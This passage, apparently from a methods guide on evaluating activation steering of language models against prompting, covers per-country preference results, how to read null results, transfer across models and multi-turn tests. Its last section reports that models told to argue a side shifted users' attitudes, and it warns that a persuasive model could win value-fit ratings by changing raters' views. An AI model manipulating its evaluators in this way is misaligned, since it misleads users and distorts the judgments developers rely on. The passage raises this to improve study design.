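The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between steering and prompting. On 50 of the questions, that instruction scored 12.6 points and corrected steering scored 15.3. A longer instruction that described the value scored 21.5, and one that gave the model a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, scored 29.2. A researcher could make steering look better or worse than prompting by choosing a different baseline prompt. Comparing steering with the best of several prompts, tuned on separate questions, avoids this problem.

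A steering method that only matches a prompt can still be useful if combining the two works better than the prompt alone. Combining the first instruction with corrected steering at half strength gave a net effect of 27.7 points on 100 questions, compared with 17.1 for the instruction alone and 12.9 for full-strength steering alone. Fluency was about the same as with full-strength steering.

An overall win over prompting can also hide failures in particular countries. Khanuja and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare steering against a prompt naming the country, with 25 test prompts for each of 22 countries. The table shows four of these countries.

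| Country | Steering won | Tied | The prompt won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Israel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Egypt | 5 | 9 | 11 |

For Egypt and Israel, naming the country worked better than steering. For Egypt, doing both won 13 comparisons and lost 5 against naming the country alone. The researchers suggest that the steering vector carries knowledge about Egypt but does not identify the country, so the model also needs the name. With 25 comparisons per country, some of these differences could be chance. Even so, a study with only Thai raters would mislead developers in Egypt about which method to use.

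### What a null result shows

A preference share near 50 percent is evidence that steering failed only when the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a null result of this kind. The researchers had American voters discuss a policy issue with a language model and measured whether their attitudes shifted toward its position. Before collecting data, they registered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. When the models were not told to argue for a side, they detected no persuasion, and the confidence interval excluded effects as small as the registered one. Researchers studying steering can do the same by deciding in advance that, say, any share below 55 percent is too small to make steering worthwhile.

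Even a precise null result can have several causes. The baseline may already express the target values. Khanuja and colleagues got more ties when steering toward the United States than toward Thailand, and they found that unprompted answers leaned heavily toward American and British culture, so there was less for steering to change. Awkward phrasing in the steered responses can also offset the benefit of a real match in values.

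Researchers can narrow down the cause with two additions to the study:

- **A check that the text changed.** People who have learned the definitions compare the steered and unsteered responses on the target value. If they see no difference, the steering was too weak or the prompts gave it nothing to work on. If they see one but the target group still has no preference, the problem may be the written profile, the choice of group or the quality of the responses.
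- **A few hand-written pairs.** A writer from the target group composes two answers that differ plainly in the target value and match in style. If raters choose the intended answer 90 percent of the time here and 50 percent on the steered pairs, the question and the raters are sound. If they split evenly on the hand-written pairs too, the study could not have detected successful steering.

The proportion of ties also helps in interpreting a preference share. A 50 percent share with few ties suggests that raters noticed a difference but disagreed about which output was better, while the same share with mostly ties suggests that they noticed no difference.

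### Other prompts, other models and longer conversations

A preference result may not hold for prompts or models that researchers didn't test. For example, a model that gives recognisably Brazilian advice about workplace disputes may give generic advice about grief. Readers learn more from results for each subject, even imprecise ones, than from a single average.

Switching models can change both the size of an effect and the ranking of methods. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the best method that Pan and colleagues tested had a net effect of 14.0 points. On a Llama model with 8 billion, the same method scored 3.4, the lowest of the three corrected methods, though the differences among the three were within the margin of error. Correction still improved every method on both models, so that finding carries over better than any particular score.

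Fine-tuning shows a similar loss. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their Brazilian experiment on two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on the same data reduced the automated error by 6.7 and 6.0 percent, less than half the smallest reduction for any country on Llama. They had not adjusted the training settings for the new models, so better results may be possible. No one from Brazil judged the Qwen models' answers, and the Brazilian preference for the tuned Llama model was not statistically significant.

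In all the preference studies of steered text described so far, raters see single answers. Over a longer conversation, the effect of an instruction at the start might weaken as more text follows it, while activation steering acts on every new token. Habits that look harmless in one answer may also become irritating when repeated. A mention of family in one response may seem typical of a country, but users will object if the model brings up their family in every reply. Researchers can test for these effects by having raters talk to both models for several turns before choosing, or by showing them the fifth reply of a prepared conversation.

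In a conversation, the model may also change the values that raters use to judge it, a problem that single answers mostly avoid. When Aldahoul and colleagues instructed models to argue for one side of an issue, participants' attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations with models not given that instruction. Participants moved less when the model argued against their own party. If raters judge how well a model fits their values after a ten-minute discussion, a persuasive model can score well partly by changing their views, and it may do so most easily with people who already lean its way. Researchers should therefore measure raters' values before and after the conversation, and assign raters to value groups by their earlier answers.
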